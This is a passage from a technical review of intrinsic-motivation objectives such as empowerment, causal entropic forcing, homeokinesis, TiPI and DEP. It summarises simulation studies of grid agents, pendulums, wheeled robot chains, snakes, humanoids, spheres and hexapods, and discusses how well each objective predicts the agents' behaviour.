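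Searching for the best probabilities of action sequences matters more at longer horizons. Another example from Jung and colleagues has three states, including a trap that the agent cannot leave. In one of the other states, two actions lead to two different results. With equal probabilities, the effective number of outcomes from this state falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. Optimising the probabilities keeps it at 2. The trap has an empowerment of zero at every horizon. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death similarly, by assuming all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. An agent that maximises empowerment should then avoid a predator even though its objective has no term for survival.

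Blahut–Arimoto is practical only for short horizons. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, reaching almost ten million at ten steps on the grid, and the cost of each pass in the version that Jung and colleagues use grows with the square of that number. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, avoid listing the sequences at all. They assume that the agent is weak, so that its actions and the noise only slightly alter the course the system would have followed anyway. The effect of each small push is then proportional to its size. A sensitivity matrix records how much a push at each moment changes the later states, and it can be split into independent directions, each with its own gain ρᵢ. If the noise is Gaussian, the capacity in bits is

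E = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with Σσᵢ = P,

where P is the total power of the agent's control signal and σᵢ is the part of it that goes into direction i.

The best division of power comes from a procedure called water-filling. It treats power as water poured into a tank whose floor is at height 1/ρᵢ under direction i, so the direction with the highest gain fills first. Suppose there are two directions with gains of 4 and 1, so their floors are at 0.25 and 1. If P is 0.5, the water rises to 0.75, which is below the second direction's floor, so all the power goes into the first direction and the empowerment is 0.79 bits. If P is 1, the water rises to 1.125, the directions receive 0.875 and 0.125, and the empowerment is 1.17 bits. The score of a weak agent therefore depends mainly on the direction in which the world responds most strongly.

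### From a score to a policy

These calculations give a map of scores, but predicting behaviour also requires a rule for how the agent moves. Under the usual greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the best expected next score, so it can get stuck. For example, if an agent with a horizon of 5 stands in the middle of a small chamber, and a large hall begins 20 steps away, every neighbouring cell may score lower than its present one, so it stays. Ji and colleagues define a policy that maximises the total of all future scores, with later scores counting for less. An agent following this policy would use the same formula for empowerment but cross the low-scoring passage to the hall, if the discount on later scores were small enough.

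Ji and colleagues also distinguish potential from effective empowerment, a distinction they credit to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state, where a skill is a way of behaving that the agent selects at the start of a run, such as "go left". Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from that state. It is the same as the capacity defined above, or a close variant of it.

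Ji and colleagues give the example of a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts from it. Skills trained for effective empowerment lead down the mountain along different trails. Ji and colleagues note that most large-scale programs for learning skills without rewards maximise something close to effective empowerment, and that recent work doesn't always distinguish the two. So the word "empowerment" in a program's description isn't enough to predict whether the agent will settle somewhere or keep moving.

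### Why a pendulum should end up upright

On a grid, an agent that maximizes empowerment keeps away from walls. In a continuous physical system, high empowerment generally goes with instability. Tiomkin and colleagues explain this with Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two almost identical states drift apart. If the largest exponent is positive, small differences grow exponentially.

Generalised empowerment has three time settings: how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how long it observes. If the agent acts for the whole period and observes only the final state, the formula gives ordinary empowerment. If it acts for a single step and observes the state after a very long wait, the gains become those that define the Lyapunov exponents, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push. If it acts for one step and observes the whole path afterward, the result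 is a quantity related to causal entropic forcing, an earlier proposal by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer. All three are large where the world amplifies small pushes. They resemble the loop gain of a homeokinetic robot, but the loop gain includes the robot's controller, while these gains come only from the body and world.

A frictionless pendulum, one metre long with a motor at its pivot, shows how this works. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, so a small displacement grows by a factor of about 23 per second. Near the bottom, gravity pulls it back. If the motor gives the pendulum a nudge of 0.1 radians per second and the agent checks the angle half a second later, the pendulum has moved 0.073 radians from the upright position, but only 0.032 from the hanging position. The same range of nudges therefore leads to more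 distinguishable angles at the top, so empowerment is higher there.

Tiomkin and colleagues limited the motor to a torque of 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of what it would take to hold the one-kilogram pendulum horizontal, so the agent could reach the top only by building up a swing. Empowerment is also higher when the pendulum is moving fast through the bottom than when it is at rest there. The moving pendulum soon leaves the region where gravity pulls back hardest, so pushes over the next half second have more effect. A greedy agent should therefore push in the direction that adds speed. In the simulation, the pendulum swung higher and higher for about 13 seconds and then balanced with only tiny torques from the motor. The same method also brought two harder systems upright, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart.

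The pendulum's agent looks for an unstable position and then stays nearly still in it, which is almost the opposite of the forecast for a homeokinetic robot, whose rule makes rest unstable. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that the greedy version could control something as complex as a humanoid robot. They leave open whether maximising empowerment could itself make a system unstable, although they don't expect this when the agent's power is limited.

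The type of noise also matters. The upright position scores higher because a nudge from the motor has a larger effect near the top, while the error in the agent's measurement of the final angle is the same size everywhere. The effect of a gust of wind grows near the top just as the motor's does, so the upright position would have no advantage if wind were the only source of uncertainty. For this reason, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, call it essential to include observation noise when comparing states.

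### Causal entropic forces and Kappen's objection

Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed their principle in 2013 as a possible physical basis for intelligent behaviour. Imagine all the paths that a system might follow over the next τ seconds from its present state, each with some probability. The entropy of this collection is the causal entropy S, and a force pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest:

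F = T ∂S/∂q.

Here q is the system's present position and T is a constant that sets the strength of the force. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, reproduces this formula and argues that his own earlier, simpler thermodynamic model already contained its main relations. Like empowerment, the principle favours states with many possible futures, but causal entropy measures the variety of futures whether or not the agent can control them.

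Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more basic problem. If time advances in steps and each new state depends only on the last one plus some fresh Gaussian noise, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. The contribution of a step depends only on the size of the noise:

s = ½ log(2π det ν) + ½,

where ν is the noise covariance. If the noise is the same in every state, so is s, and so is the total. The entropy then has no slope, and the force is zero everywhere.

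The pendulum's paths spread out more when they start at the top, but the entropy of a whole path doesn't measure that spread. Suppose that, at some fixed resolution, each step adds 2 bits of fresh uncertainty. A path of ten steps then has 20 bits of entropy wherever it starts, because the next position is always equally uncertain given the current one. The spread would instead increase the entropy of the final position taken by itself. TiPI depends on the same difference between accumulated spread and fresh noise.

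Kappen allows for some exceptions. Walls that absorb the system would make the entropy depend on the starting point, but the walls in the original examples were elastic. The argument also fails if the observer can't see some of the variables. This might explain the examples of tool use and social cooperation, but it would not explain the simpler ones, a particle in a box and a balanced pole. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite. One can replace it with an entropy relative to some reference motion, but Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify that motion.

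The objection implies that the published formula, applied literally to the particle or the pole, predicts no force. The simulated systems could still have moved as reported, but then something else in those simulations must have produced the motion.

The objection doesn't apply to empowerment, because empowerment measures the agent's effect on the outcome, which varies from state to state even when the noise doesn't. Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of a television showing static, which has high entropy but adds nothing to empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels. They call the one-step, whole-path version of their formula "kicked" causal entropic forcing, because it counts only the variety that the agent's first push can cause. This version also led to an upright pendulum when observations were noisy.

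### The radius of what an agent can reach

Researchers had long noticed that high-scoring states tend to be central ones, such as the middle of a room. Ji and colleagues prove a precise version of this, in which a state's potential empowerment equals the radius of a set of probability distributions. The set contains the distribution over future states that results from each policy the agent could follow from that state. Its centre is the distribution whose greatest divergence from any member of the set is as small as possible, and its radius is that greatest divergence.

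For example, suppose that an agent can reliably reach any one of four rooms. Its extreme policies are the four that always end in one particular room, and the centre is the distribution that gives each room a probability of one quarter. Each extreme policy diverges from this centre by log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which matches the result from counting the rooms. The theorem extends the idea to noisy and continuous worlds, where nobody can count outcomes. The favoured state has the largest radius and need not be in the middle of the floor plan. In one of the paper's grids, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to areas that are otherwise closed. The optimal agent fetches the key, then goes to the middle of the room. This very simple form of resource acquisition follows directly from the score.

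Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to expected reward in worlds with finitely many states. Suppose someone assigns random rewards to the states, with no bias towards any of them, and the agent then picks its best skill. Its expected reward is at least a fixed fraction of the mutual information between its skills and its future states. This is only a lower bound, so it does not rank states by expected reward. A state with two reliable destinations can have more empowerment than one with three unreliable destinations but offer less expected reward. The guarantee fails if the rewards vary mainly in ways that the agent's skills don't affect.

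Continuous worlds cause a more serious problem. Suppose that an agent can place a fingertip anywhere along a one-millimetre line, and that neither the finger nor the sensor has any noise. Dividing the line into 1,000 segments gives the agent a choice of 1,000 outcomes, or about 10 bits. A million segments give about 20 bits. The line can be divided without limit, so the agent's empowerment is infinite even though it can move its fingertip only one millimetre. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that any number of distinguishable skills can fit inside an arbitrarily small region. If the reward varies smoothly across space, these skills all earn almost the same reward.

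If the agent has a finite list of actions instead, the scores stay finite but may become useless. Jung and colleagues point out that in a noise-free continuous world, different actions nearly always lead to at least slightly different states. Every state then has the maximum score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. They therefore add a little Gaussian noise to their simulations, which they interpret as the limited resolution of the agent's sensors or actions.

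This solves the technical problem but makes the result depend heavily on the sensor resolution the designer chooses. A sensor that measures the fingertip's position to a thousandth of a millimetre can distinguish about 1,000 positions along the line, which gives about 10 bits. A sensor that measures the agent's position in a ten-metre hall to the nearest metre can distinguish about ten, which gives about 3.3 bits. An agent that had to choose would therefore give up access to the hall to keep its finger free to move.

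### Probing with feedback

The original definition assumes that the agent commits to its whole sequence in advance. In a deterministic world, this makes no difference. In a noisy one, it can badly underestimate what the agent can do, as someone who has to cross a windy bridge blindfolded will do worse than someone who can see. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, therefore define process empowerment, which replaces the fixed sequences that probe a state's options with policies that react to each new sensor reading:

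E = max I(S′; all earlier readings and actions | s).

The test environment is a grid called Windy Bridge. A narrow bridge, three cells long, crosses water to a large open area, and random gusts can push the agent to a neighbouring cell. An agent that falls in the water can no longer affect anything. With fixed action sequences, the score drops towards the middle of the bridge because many of the sequences end in the water. A greedy agent on the near side would therefore stay there. With feedback, the probing policies can correct for the wind, and the score rises steadily all the way across. The two measures agree when there is no wind and differ more as the wind gets stronger.

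Process empowerment also has a drawback, because the earlier readings in the formula include events that the agent didn't cause. Suppose the wind flips a coin at the first step, the agent sees how it lands, and the coin then lies still. The agent has no control over the coin, but the earlier reading predicts the final one perfectly, so the process empowerment is 1 bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of the observed states and mention a variant that would leave it out. They chose the present form because they could calculate it with an extension of Blahut–Arimoto. The skill-based definition used by Ji and colleagues avoids the problem. Its skills can react to the wind, but the formula counts only the information that the final state gives about which skill was chosen, which is zero for the coin.

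### Horizon, noise and sensor choice

The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in a closed room. The table gives the empowerment, in bits, of three positions in an 11-by-11-cell room for the agent that can move in four directions or stay put.

| Horizon | Centre | Middle of a wall | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 5 steps | 5.93 | 5.17 | 4.39 |
| 10 steps | 6.92 | 6.51 | 6.04 |
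| 20 steps | 6.92 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

With a horizon of 1, the agent steps away from the wall and then has no preference among the remaining cells. With a horizon of 5 or 10, only the centre has the top score, so a greedy agent should go there and stay. With a horizon of 20, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so it has no reason to leave the corner. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always strengthen the tendency to keep options open, and if the agent can undo everything it does, a long enough horizon removes that tendency.

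How highly a doorway scores also depends on the horizon. Ji and colleagues calculated scores for two rooms joined by a narrow opening. When the agent looked about one step ahead on average, the high scores were at the opening and in the middle of each room. When it looked about 19 steps ahead, they were concentrated at the opening, from which it could reach either room quickly. Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells with the highest ten-step scores in a maze were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others.

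Noise changes the forecast most where mistakes are permanent. Suppose a cliff replaces one wall of the room, and the sensor reports any fall simply as "fallen". Without noise, an agent at the edge has 37 outcomes at a horizon of 5, the 36 cells it could reach beside a wall plus the fall, so it should treat the cliff almost exactly like a wall. If its steps sometimes go astray, many sequences that used to end in different cells will sometimes end in a fall, so the score at the edge drops and the agent should keep further away. Noise that builds up from step to step also limits the useful horizon, because a long fixed sequence barely determines where the agent ends up. Probing with feedback reduces both effects.

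Changing the sensors can reverse the forecast. Suppose the agent in the room has no position sensor, only a touch sensor on each of its four sides, and a horizon of 3. In the middle of the room, it can't reach a wall within three steps, so every sequence ends with the same reading and its empowerment is zero. Near one wall, it can choose between touching and not touching, which gives it 1 bit. In a corner, it can touch either wall, both or neither, which gives it 2 bits. The agent should now stay in corners, which it avoided when it could sense its position.

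Klyubin and colleagues show the same dependence with a box on an open grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, the five-step score rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent can choose where both it and the box end up. If the box is fixed in place, it blocks some paths, and the score falls to as little as 5.86 bits beside it. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent should therefore approach the box in the first case, move away from it in the second and ignore it in the third.

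## Simulated robots driven by homeokinesis and predictive information

Researchers have tested predictions about homeokinesis, TiPI and DEP mostly in simulation, where they can run a robot for a simulated day, restart it from exactly the same pose, or switch off the learning rule mid-run. The most informative studies use these options to separate the rule's effect from what the body would have done without it.

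### Wheels without a common controller

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, simulated single robots and chains of three and five in an empty eight-by-eight-metre arena. Each robot was a disc 10 centimetres across with two driven wheels, and hinges connected neighbouring robots. The controllers read only the actual wheel speeds and set only target speeds, both sorted into four ranges from fast backwards to fast forwards. A learning rule adjusted each controller ten times a second to raise the mutual information between one reading and the next. Each run lasted a million updates, or about 27.5 simulated hours.

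The study compared giving each robot a single controller, which read and drove both wheels, with giving each wheel its own controller, which read only that wheel's speed. The controllers didn't communicate, so they could affect one another only through forces passed along by the hinges. A chain travels only if most of its wheels turn the same way, so Zahedi and colleagues measured coordination indirectly, by dividing the arena into 400 squares and recording how evenly the middle robot visited them.

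All six arrangements eventually covered the arena. The chain of five with a controller for each wheel was the fastest to explore it well, followed by the chain of three with a controller for each wheel. The arrangements with one controller per robot all did worse. Zahedi and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, because a longer chain disturbs each wheel more and a controller that reads only one wheel has less information to help it compensate.

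The researchers explained the effect of length by examining the learned controllers. In the chain of three, a wheel turning fast in one direction had a probability of about 0.6 of keeping that direction at each update. If only one wheel's controller changes its command, the other wheels drag that wheel along. The chain reverses only if at least two of its robots, and so four wheels, change direction together, which has a probability of roughly 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. The controllers in the chain of five were very similar, but three robots have to change together, so the same estimate gives 0.4 per cent. The researchers arrived at this explanation after the runs, but it also predicts that a chain of seven should hold its course for even longer.

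The advantage of separate wheel controllers is harder to explain, because a joint controller can do everything that two separate ones can, so a perfect maximiser would do at least as well with it. Zahedi and colleagues merged the two wheel controllers that a single robot had learned into one joint controller and ran another million updates. The merged controller hardly changed and the robot kept its better behaviour, so the earlier joint controller had settled on a poor solution when a better one was available. The researchers suggest that separate control rules out many of these poor solutions, but they haven't proved it. As with the single neuron, assuming that the robot will maximise its objective gives the wrong forecast.

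A higher predictive information score doesn't necessarily mean more exploration. A single robot with separate wheel controllers reached 4.01 bits, compared with only 2.39 bits for each robot in the chain of five, but the chain explored the arena much sooner. The designers' choices also mattered, since sorting speeds into more than eight ranges instead of four reduced coordination. The study gives one result per arrangement without the spread over repeated runs, so it doesn't show how reliable the ranking is.

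Some of this coordination doesn't need learning. In an earlier study of a chain of five robots, Der, Güttler and Ay gave each wheel one neuron with a fixed connection strength and tried different strengths. According to Martius and colleagues, the predictive information of a single wheel's sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the chain to move around. The connection strength at which this happened was near the bifurcation point that theory gives for a single neuron, but the cooperation of ten wheels at about that strength was found by experiment.

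### A robot snake with no learning

A simulated robot from Claudius Gros's group in Frankfurt is close to a control experiment for the chains, because its controller doesn't learn and doesn't calculate information or prediction error. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot, a snake of five two-wheeled cars joined by springy hinges. One neuron controls each wheel, and its only input is the wheel's own angle. The neuron sets a target position, and a simulated spring pulls the wheel towards it, much as a connecting rod turns the wheel of a steam engine.

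The snake wriggles when it moves fast on flat ground, turns on slopes and reverses when it hits a wall. When it runs into a movable box, its body bends and it pushes the box around in a tightening spiral, slowing down until it stops and backs away.

Kubandt and colleagues explain the reversals using limit cycles, which are repeating sequences of states. The equations are the same for forward and backward motion, so the snake has a limit cycle for each. A wall destroys the forward cycle, and the wheels and neurons then drift into the backward one. The box has the same effect once it has slowed the snake enough. Someone who knew about the two cycles could have predicted the reversal at a wall. The spiral is harder to foresee, and the explanation came afterwards. It occurs because the box resists one side of the body more than the other, so the wheels on the two sides turn at different speeds.

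A researcher who saw a robot with an intrinsic objective reverse at walls or push boxes therefore couldn't attribute the behavior to the objective without further evidence. But the comparison is limited because the snake's neurons differ from those in the chains, and nobody in these studies ran the same body with both kinds of controller. The designers also chose the snake's settings by hand. On level ground, the snake can't keep moving if the spring constant is below about 0.54, and one of the stiffer settings made its tail swing widely and irregularly. Homeokinesis and TiPI are meant to find a suitable working range automatically, so their contribution may be to tune the feedback that makes a body lively.

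In *When the goal is to generate a series of activities*, Koglin, Sándor and Gros (2019), from the same group, simulated a two-jointed arm that follows one of three moving objects for a while, then leaves and searches for another. The designers programmed both the attraction and the departure, though an onlooker could easily mistake the behaviour for curiosity. The arm loses energy as it approaches an object and gains energy after staying close to it, until it moves off. Even so, the details of its behaviour weren't obvious in advance. The arm usually went straight back to the object it had just left, and in three versions of the program it followed a different one next only 17, 7 and 14 per cent of the time.

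### A body that needs the learning rule

Fixed controllers with well-chosen settings can make the wheeled chains travel. Martius and colleagues also simulated a more demanding body called the Armband, a flexible ring with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Each joint has one neuron, which reads only that joint's position and follows the TiPI rule. The motors are too weak to hold the ring round against gravity, so it sags and can't simply roll like a wheel.

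With the connection strengths fixed and the biases at zero, no setting made the Armband travel far. Martius and colleagues then let the rule change the biases and measured how far the robot went in 10 simulated minutes, with 10 runs at each learning rate. It travelled a substantial distance only when the learning rate was above a threshold, and it did so over a wide range of rates above it. Setting the rate to zero during a run stopped the robot, and restoring the rate started it again. This is much stronger evidence for the rule's effect than movement alone, because the body and surroundings stayed the same.

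The rolling Armband climbed over some obstacles and reversed at others, and several times it began to jump. The one-neuron calculation predicts that each neuron will keep switching between its two states, but not that 18 of them will settle into a common rolling motion. The distances averaged over ten runs show that the robot reliably travels when the learning rate is suitable. They don't show whether it used the same gait or made the same jumps in every run.

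### The humanoid in four places

Martius and colleagues also simulated a humanoid with 17 joints. A single controller that received only the joint angles drove all of them. They put the humanoid on flat ground, hung it from a bungee-like spring, attached it to a high bar and dropped it into a narrow pit. In each place they made three runs of 40 simulated minutes, one starting with the humanoid upright, one with it tilted forward by half a degree and one with it tilted by 5 degrees. All 12 runs began with the same controller, which had learned for a while on the bungee. The simulation had no added noise, so any difference between runs in the same place came from the starting tilt.

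To compare the runs, the researchers recorded the controller's connection strengths every second, averaged the differences between runs over time and grouped the most similar runs. The three runs from each place were grouped together. The pit produced the most distinctive controllers, followed by the high bar, while those from the ground and the bungee were fairly similar. The surroundings therefore had a repeatable effect on the controller, although three runs per place is a small number. But the comparison used averages and ignored the signs of the connection strengths, because reversing them often gives the same kind of motion. Two runs could therefore count as similar even if they followed quite different courses.

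The humanoid's movement consisted of a series of fairly simple patterns. Martius and colleagues cut a 40-minute bungee run into pieces and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of joint angles responsible for most of the movement. They then counted the combinations needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation. Short pieces needed few because the joints moved together in a regular pattern, and longer pieces needed more because they contained several patterns. Ten-second pieces close together in time were similar, but the movement then changed, and some earlier patterns came back. The movement was less complex with the learning rule switched off.

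This fits the forecast that a robot maximising predictive information will behave in varied but orderly ways. The researchers expected simple patterns, but they chose this way of measuring them only after several standard methods had failed, apparently because the patterns changed too quickly. They didn't name the patterns before the runs, so although the experiment supports the general forecast and shows that where the robot is influences the kind of behaviour, it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which movements would appear or in what order.

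### Rolling spheres and walking hexapods

Symmetry makes the behavior of some robots easier to predict than a humanoid's. In *Let It Roll*, Der, Martius and Hesse (2006) studied how coordinated movement emerges in a spherical robot. In a later version of the sphere, motors slide three heavy masses along three perpendicular axes inside the shell, and sensors measure how far each axis tilts from the horizontal. Since the axes are interchangeable, a forecaster can list the basic motions in advance: rolling about each axis in either direction.

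Der and Martius's *The Playful Machine* describes homeokinetic snakes and humanoids whose behavior is harder to predict. The snakes coil and jump, and two humanoids that meet may grapple as if wrestling. The homeokinetic rule has no term for opponents, so "wrestling" is an onlooker's description of two bodies that disturb each other's sensor readings. The theory gives a reason to expect vigorous movement in both cases, but not coiling or wrestling in particular, and another run may not repeat them.

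Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2019), in *Autonomous Identification and Goal-Directed Invocation of Event-Predictive Behavioral Primitives*, studied the sphere more systematically, this time with DEP. They simulated it in a large square arena in 10 runs of 90 simulated minutes, with a little noise in the sensors and motors. Usually one mass stayed at the centre of its axis while the other two moved back and forth out of step, so the sphere rolled about that mass's axis. Hitting a wall disrupted this rhythm, and the DEP rule amplified the disturbance, sometimes until the sphere began rolling about another axis. The researchers had also added a rule to DEP that shifted the central mass after a long spell of steady rolling, which made the sphere curve to one side.

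The SUBMODES program divided the movement into separate behaviours. It trained a small network to predict the current motion and took a sudden rise in prediction error to mean that the motion had changed. It then looked for an earlier network that fitted the new motion and created another if none did. Over the 10 runs it learned an average of 15 networks, with a standard deviation of 1.7. This is roughly the number the sphere's symmetry suggests, since three axes, two rolling directions and three courses (straight, left and right) would give 18 combinations. The match is loose because the number of networks also depends on the threshold for a sudden rise in error. Similar totals also don't prove that every run produced the same motions.

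DEP lets us predict that a strong disturbance should be able to end one of the sphere's rhythms and start another, but it is much harder to predict which axis the sphere will roll around after a particular collision. The curved rolling was foreseeable because Gumbsch and colleagues had added the rule that shifts the mass.

They also tested DEP on a six-legged robot with 18 driven joints on open ground. It developed a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing, as well as a trot and mixtures of the two. Der and Martius had already seen the tripod gait in their 2015 study of DEP, which suggests that it suits this combination of body and rule. But the gaits didn't come from the general rule alone, because the designers chose an inverse model for this robot that favoured circular or oval leg movements. Over 10 runs, SUBMODES learned an average of 18 networks,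 with a standard deviation of 2.9.

The most useful comparison between DEP and random controllers came from a task in which the robots had to reach a small target area 60 body lengths away. After exploring with DEP, SUBMODES steered using only the networks it had learned. From the tenth round of training onwards, the hexapod reached more than 90 per cent of the targets in time. Gumbsch and colleagues also replaced DEP exploration with 30 controllers that had fixed random connections. The sphere then reached fewer than 20 per cent of its targets, and the hexapod reached none, because none of the random controllers could make it walk. Feedback through a complex body therefore doesn't always produce useful movement, and in this task DEP added something that random connections lacked.

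### Adding predictive information to a reward

In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested whether predictive information helps a robot learn a task, as it might if it helps the robot discover the regular movements its body can make. They scored each episode by the task's reward plus a small bonus for the predictive information in the sensor readings, and they advised against this method in general. Their learning program tried random changes to a controller, ran an episode with each and shifted the controller towards the changes that scored better. Each such update was one batch.

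The first task was to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it near the centre of a track. The controller earned a reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. This reward conflicts with the bonus for predictive information, because a balanced pole gives nearly constant readings, which contain almost no predictive information. In 100 runs at each setting, the bonus sped up learning during the first 4,000 batches. After about 5,000 batches, most controllers trained with the bonus were no better than those trained without it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

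In the second task, a hexapod with 12 driven joints had to walk as far as possible from its starting point. The controller, body and reward already suited the task, and the robot learned it within 250 batches. The bonus made no noticeable difference in 100 runs at each setting.

In the third and hardest task, another hexapod had to climb out of a walled enclosure and received no reward until it was outside. Its controller had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in gait. The table shows roughly how many batches the robot needed, on average over 30 runs, before it could get 5 metres beyond the walls. The bonus was weighted at 1 per cent.

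| Height of the walls | Batches without the bonus | Batches with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 metres | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 metres | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The bonus made learning five times faster with the highest walls. After further training, though, the robots with the bonus performed no better than the others, and sometimes worse. A later paper, *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016), also summarises the result as an early benefit followed by weaker final performance.

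Zahedi and colleagues also tried a simpler bonus for entropy, which rewards varied sensor readings whether or not they are predictable. This bonus did at least as well as predictive information throughout. They argue that a robot that earns nothing until it escapes benefits from anything that makes it move around, because moving makes it more likely to find the reward. If so, the early benefit came mainly from variety. Once the robot has found the reward, a permanent bonus for variety can pull it away from the best solution, so they suggest reducing the bonus over time.

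The researchers write that the results contradicted their intuition, which came from earlier successes with predictive information. This is a rare case of specialists reporting that their own forecast about the objective had failed. Their results don't refute the experiments on the Armband and the humanoid, where a rule changed the controller at every step by following the gradient of TiPI. In the reward experiments, predictive information was only part of a score given at the end of each episode, and the search relied on random trials. How well a robot behaves under one of these objectives depends heavily on the procedure used to optimize it.

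### What simulations and videos can show

Simulation is particularly good for showing cause and effect, because researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. They can also run a simulation enough times to measure how much the results vary. However, simulation can't establish whether the same behaviour would persist in a real machine, with worn joints, delayed signals and slippery floors.

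The Armband, the humanoid, the sphere, the DEP hexapod, the hexapod in the enclosure and the Frankfurt snake all ran in the same simulator as well, LpzRobots. *Sphere Robot With Sox Controller In Different Terrains*, a Goethe University Frankfurt project that ran a homeokinetic controller in LpzRobots, credits Der and Martius with the controller and their group with the simulator. Sharing a simulator makes experiments easier to repeat. But if it models friction or collisions unrealistically, the same error could affect all of these robots. This matters because most of their interesting behaviour involves contact with the ground or a wall.

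Videos are weaker evidence than repeated measurements. A video of a simulated snake jumping proves that it can jump, but doesn't show how often it jumps across runs. Martius and colleagues first offered videos as evidence of the variety in the humanoid's behavior, then looked for more objective measures. In the videos, the humanoid seemed to move very differently on the ground and on the bungee, but its controllers in the two places were fairly similar. Either the movements looked more different than they were, or the comparison of controllers missed the difference.

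A better test would specify the behaviours in advance, count them over many runs, and repeat the runs in the same body without the learning rule. The last step matters most for behaviour that looks purposeful. Someone watching a short clip of the Frankfurt snake pushing its box could easily think the robot was investigating an object, and would have to see the controller to know that each of the ten wheels was responding to its own angle.

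## Simulated agents that maximise their own empowerment

Researchers first tested the idea by calculating empowerment scores for small grids. By 2026 they had trained agents that gather wood, make tools and fight off enemies in a survival game. The scores show which states an agent should prefer, but in several of these experiments the program's procedure for reaching those states determined what the agent did.

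### Grids and a pole on a cart

In their 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues calculated an empowerment score for every cell around a box and in a maze, but they did not simulate a moving agent. Readers could infer from the maps of these scores where an agent would go. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent can reach 46 cells in five steps from the best cell and only 11 from the worst. An agent that followed these maps should leave dead ends and stay close to a box that it can push and see.

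Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, had an agent choose its actions by their empowerment score. The agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged to the top, and could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Before each push, it calculated how much influence either option would give it over the pole's angle through the next ten pushes, a period of about 0.6 seconds, and chose the option with the higher score. The score is zero if the pole leans so far that it will fall whatever the agent does.

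The researchers considered balancing the natural task for this system, and for a pole at rest the upright position did score highest. When they also varied the pole's speed, the highest scores unexpectedly went, by a margin of 0.07 bits, to states in which the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the upright. Someone predicting from the scores alone might have expected the agent to seek those states. The agent balanced the pole in the ordinary way, because its pushes could not bring the pole into those states and keep it there. Intuition therefore gave the right forecast, whereas the more careful forecast from the scores would have been wrong without a calculation of what the agent could reach.

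The same paper used empowerment to evolve sensors. A simulated agent stood on a grid near a signal source, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points received the strongest signal. An evolutionary program rearranged the points to raise the agent's four-step empowerment. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact blobs that registered the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they were thin arcs that registered only its direction. The program did not specify two designs or a sudden change between them. In earlier runs of this experiment, agents far from the source had evolved almost the same sensor every time, while those close to it had evolved various sensors with equal scores. The result is therefore harder to predict when more solutions score equally well.

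### A taxi, a bicycle and a gymnast

Jung and colleagues began with a small grid from reinforcement learning research, in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and drops them off at another. They calculated three-step empowerment for each of the 500 possible situations. As on other grids, the score was high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination, because the taxi has the extra option of picking up or dropping off there. These are the places a designer would choose as goals. However, part of the destination's high score is an accident of the simulation, because a delivery ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the centre, where it has more options.

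They then ran agents on three standard control problems, expecting high empowerment scores to coincide with the goals that engineers usually set. In one, the motor was too weak to lift a pendulum directly. Looking three actions ahead, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there for the rest of the 20-second run. It followed almost the same course as a controller the researchers had optimised for this task.

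The bicycle moved at a constant speed, and the agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebars. The program treated a lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, after which no action had any effect, so a fallen bicycle had zero empowerment. The researchers started the bicycle leaning up to 10 degrees either way and tipping at various speeds. The agent kept it upright from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the failures no rider could have prevented the fall. In one case the agent recovered from a start but not from its mirror image, although by symmetry the outcomes should have matched. The researchers traced the difference to errors in their estimate of empowerment, and it disappeared when they used more samples.

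The third machine, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast hanging from a bar, with a motor only at the hips. It swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. Its two basic actions, full force in either direction, are too crude for balancing, so the researchers added a third "balance" action, which used a standard control method they had worked out for the handstand position. That action is useless for swinging up, so the swing is good evidence for the forecast, but the balancing depended much more on the researchers' design.

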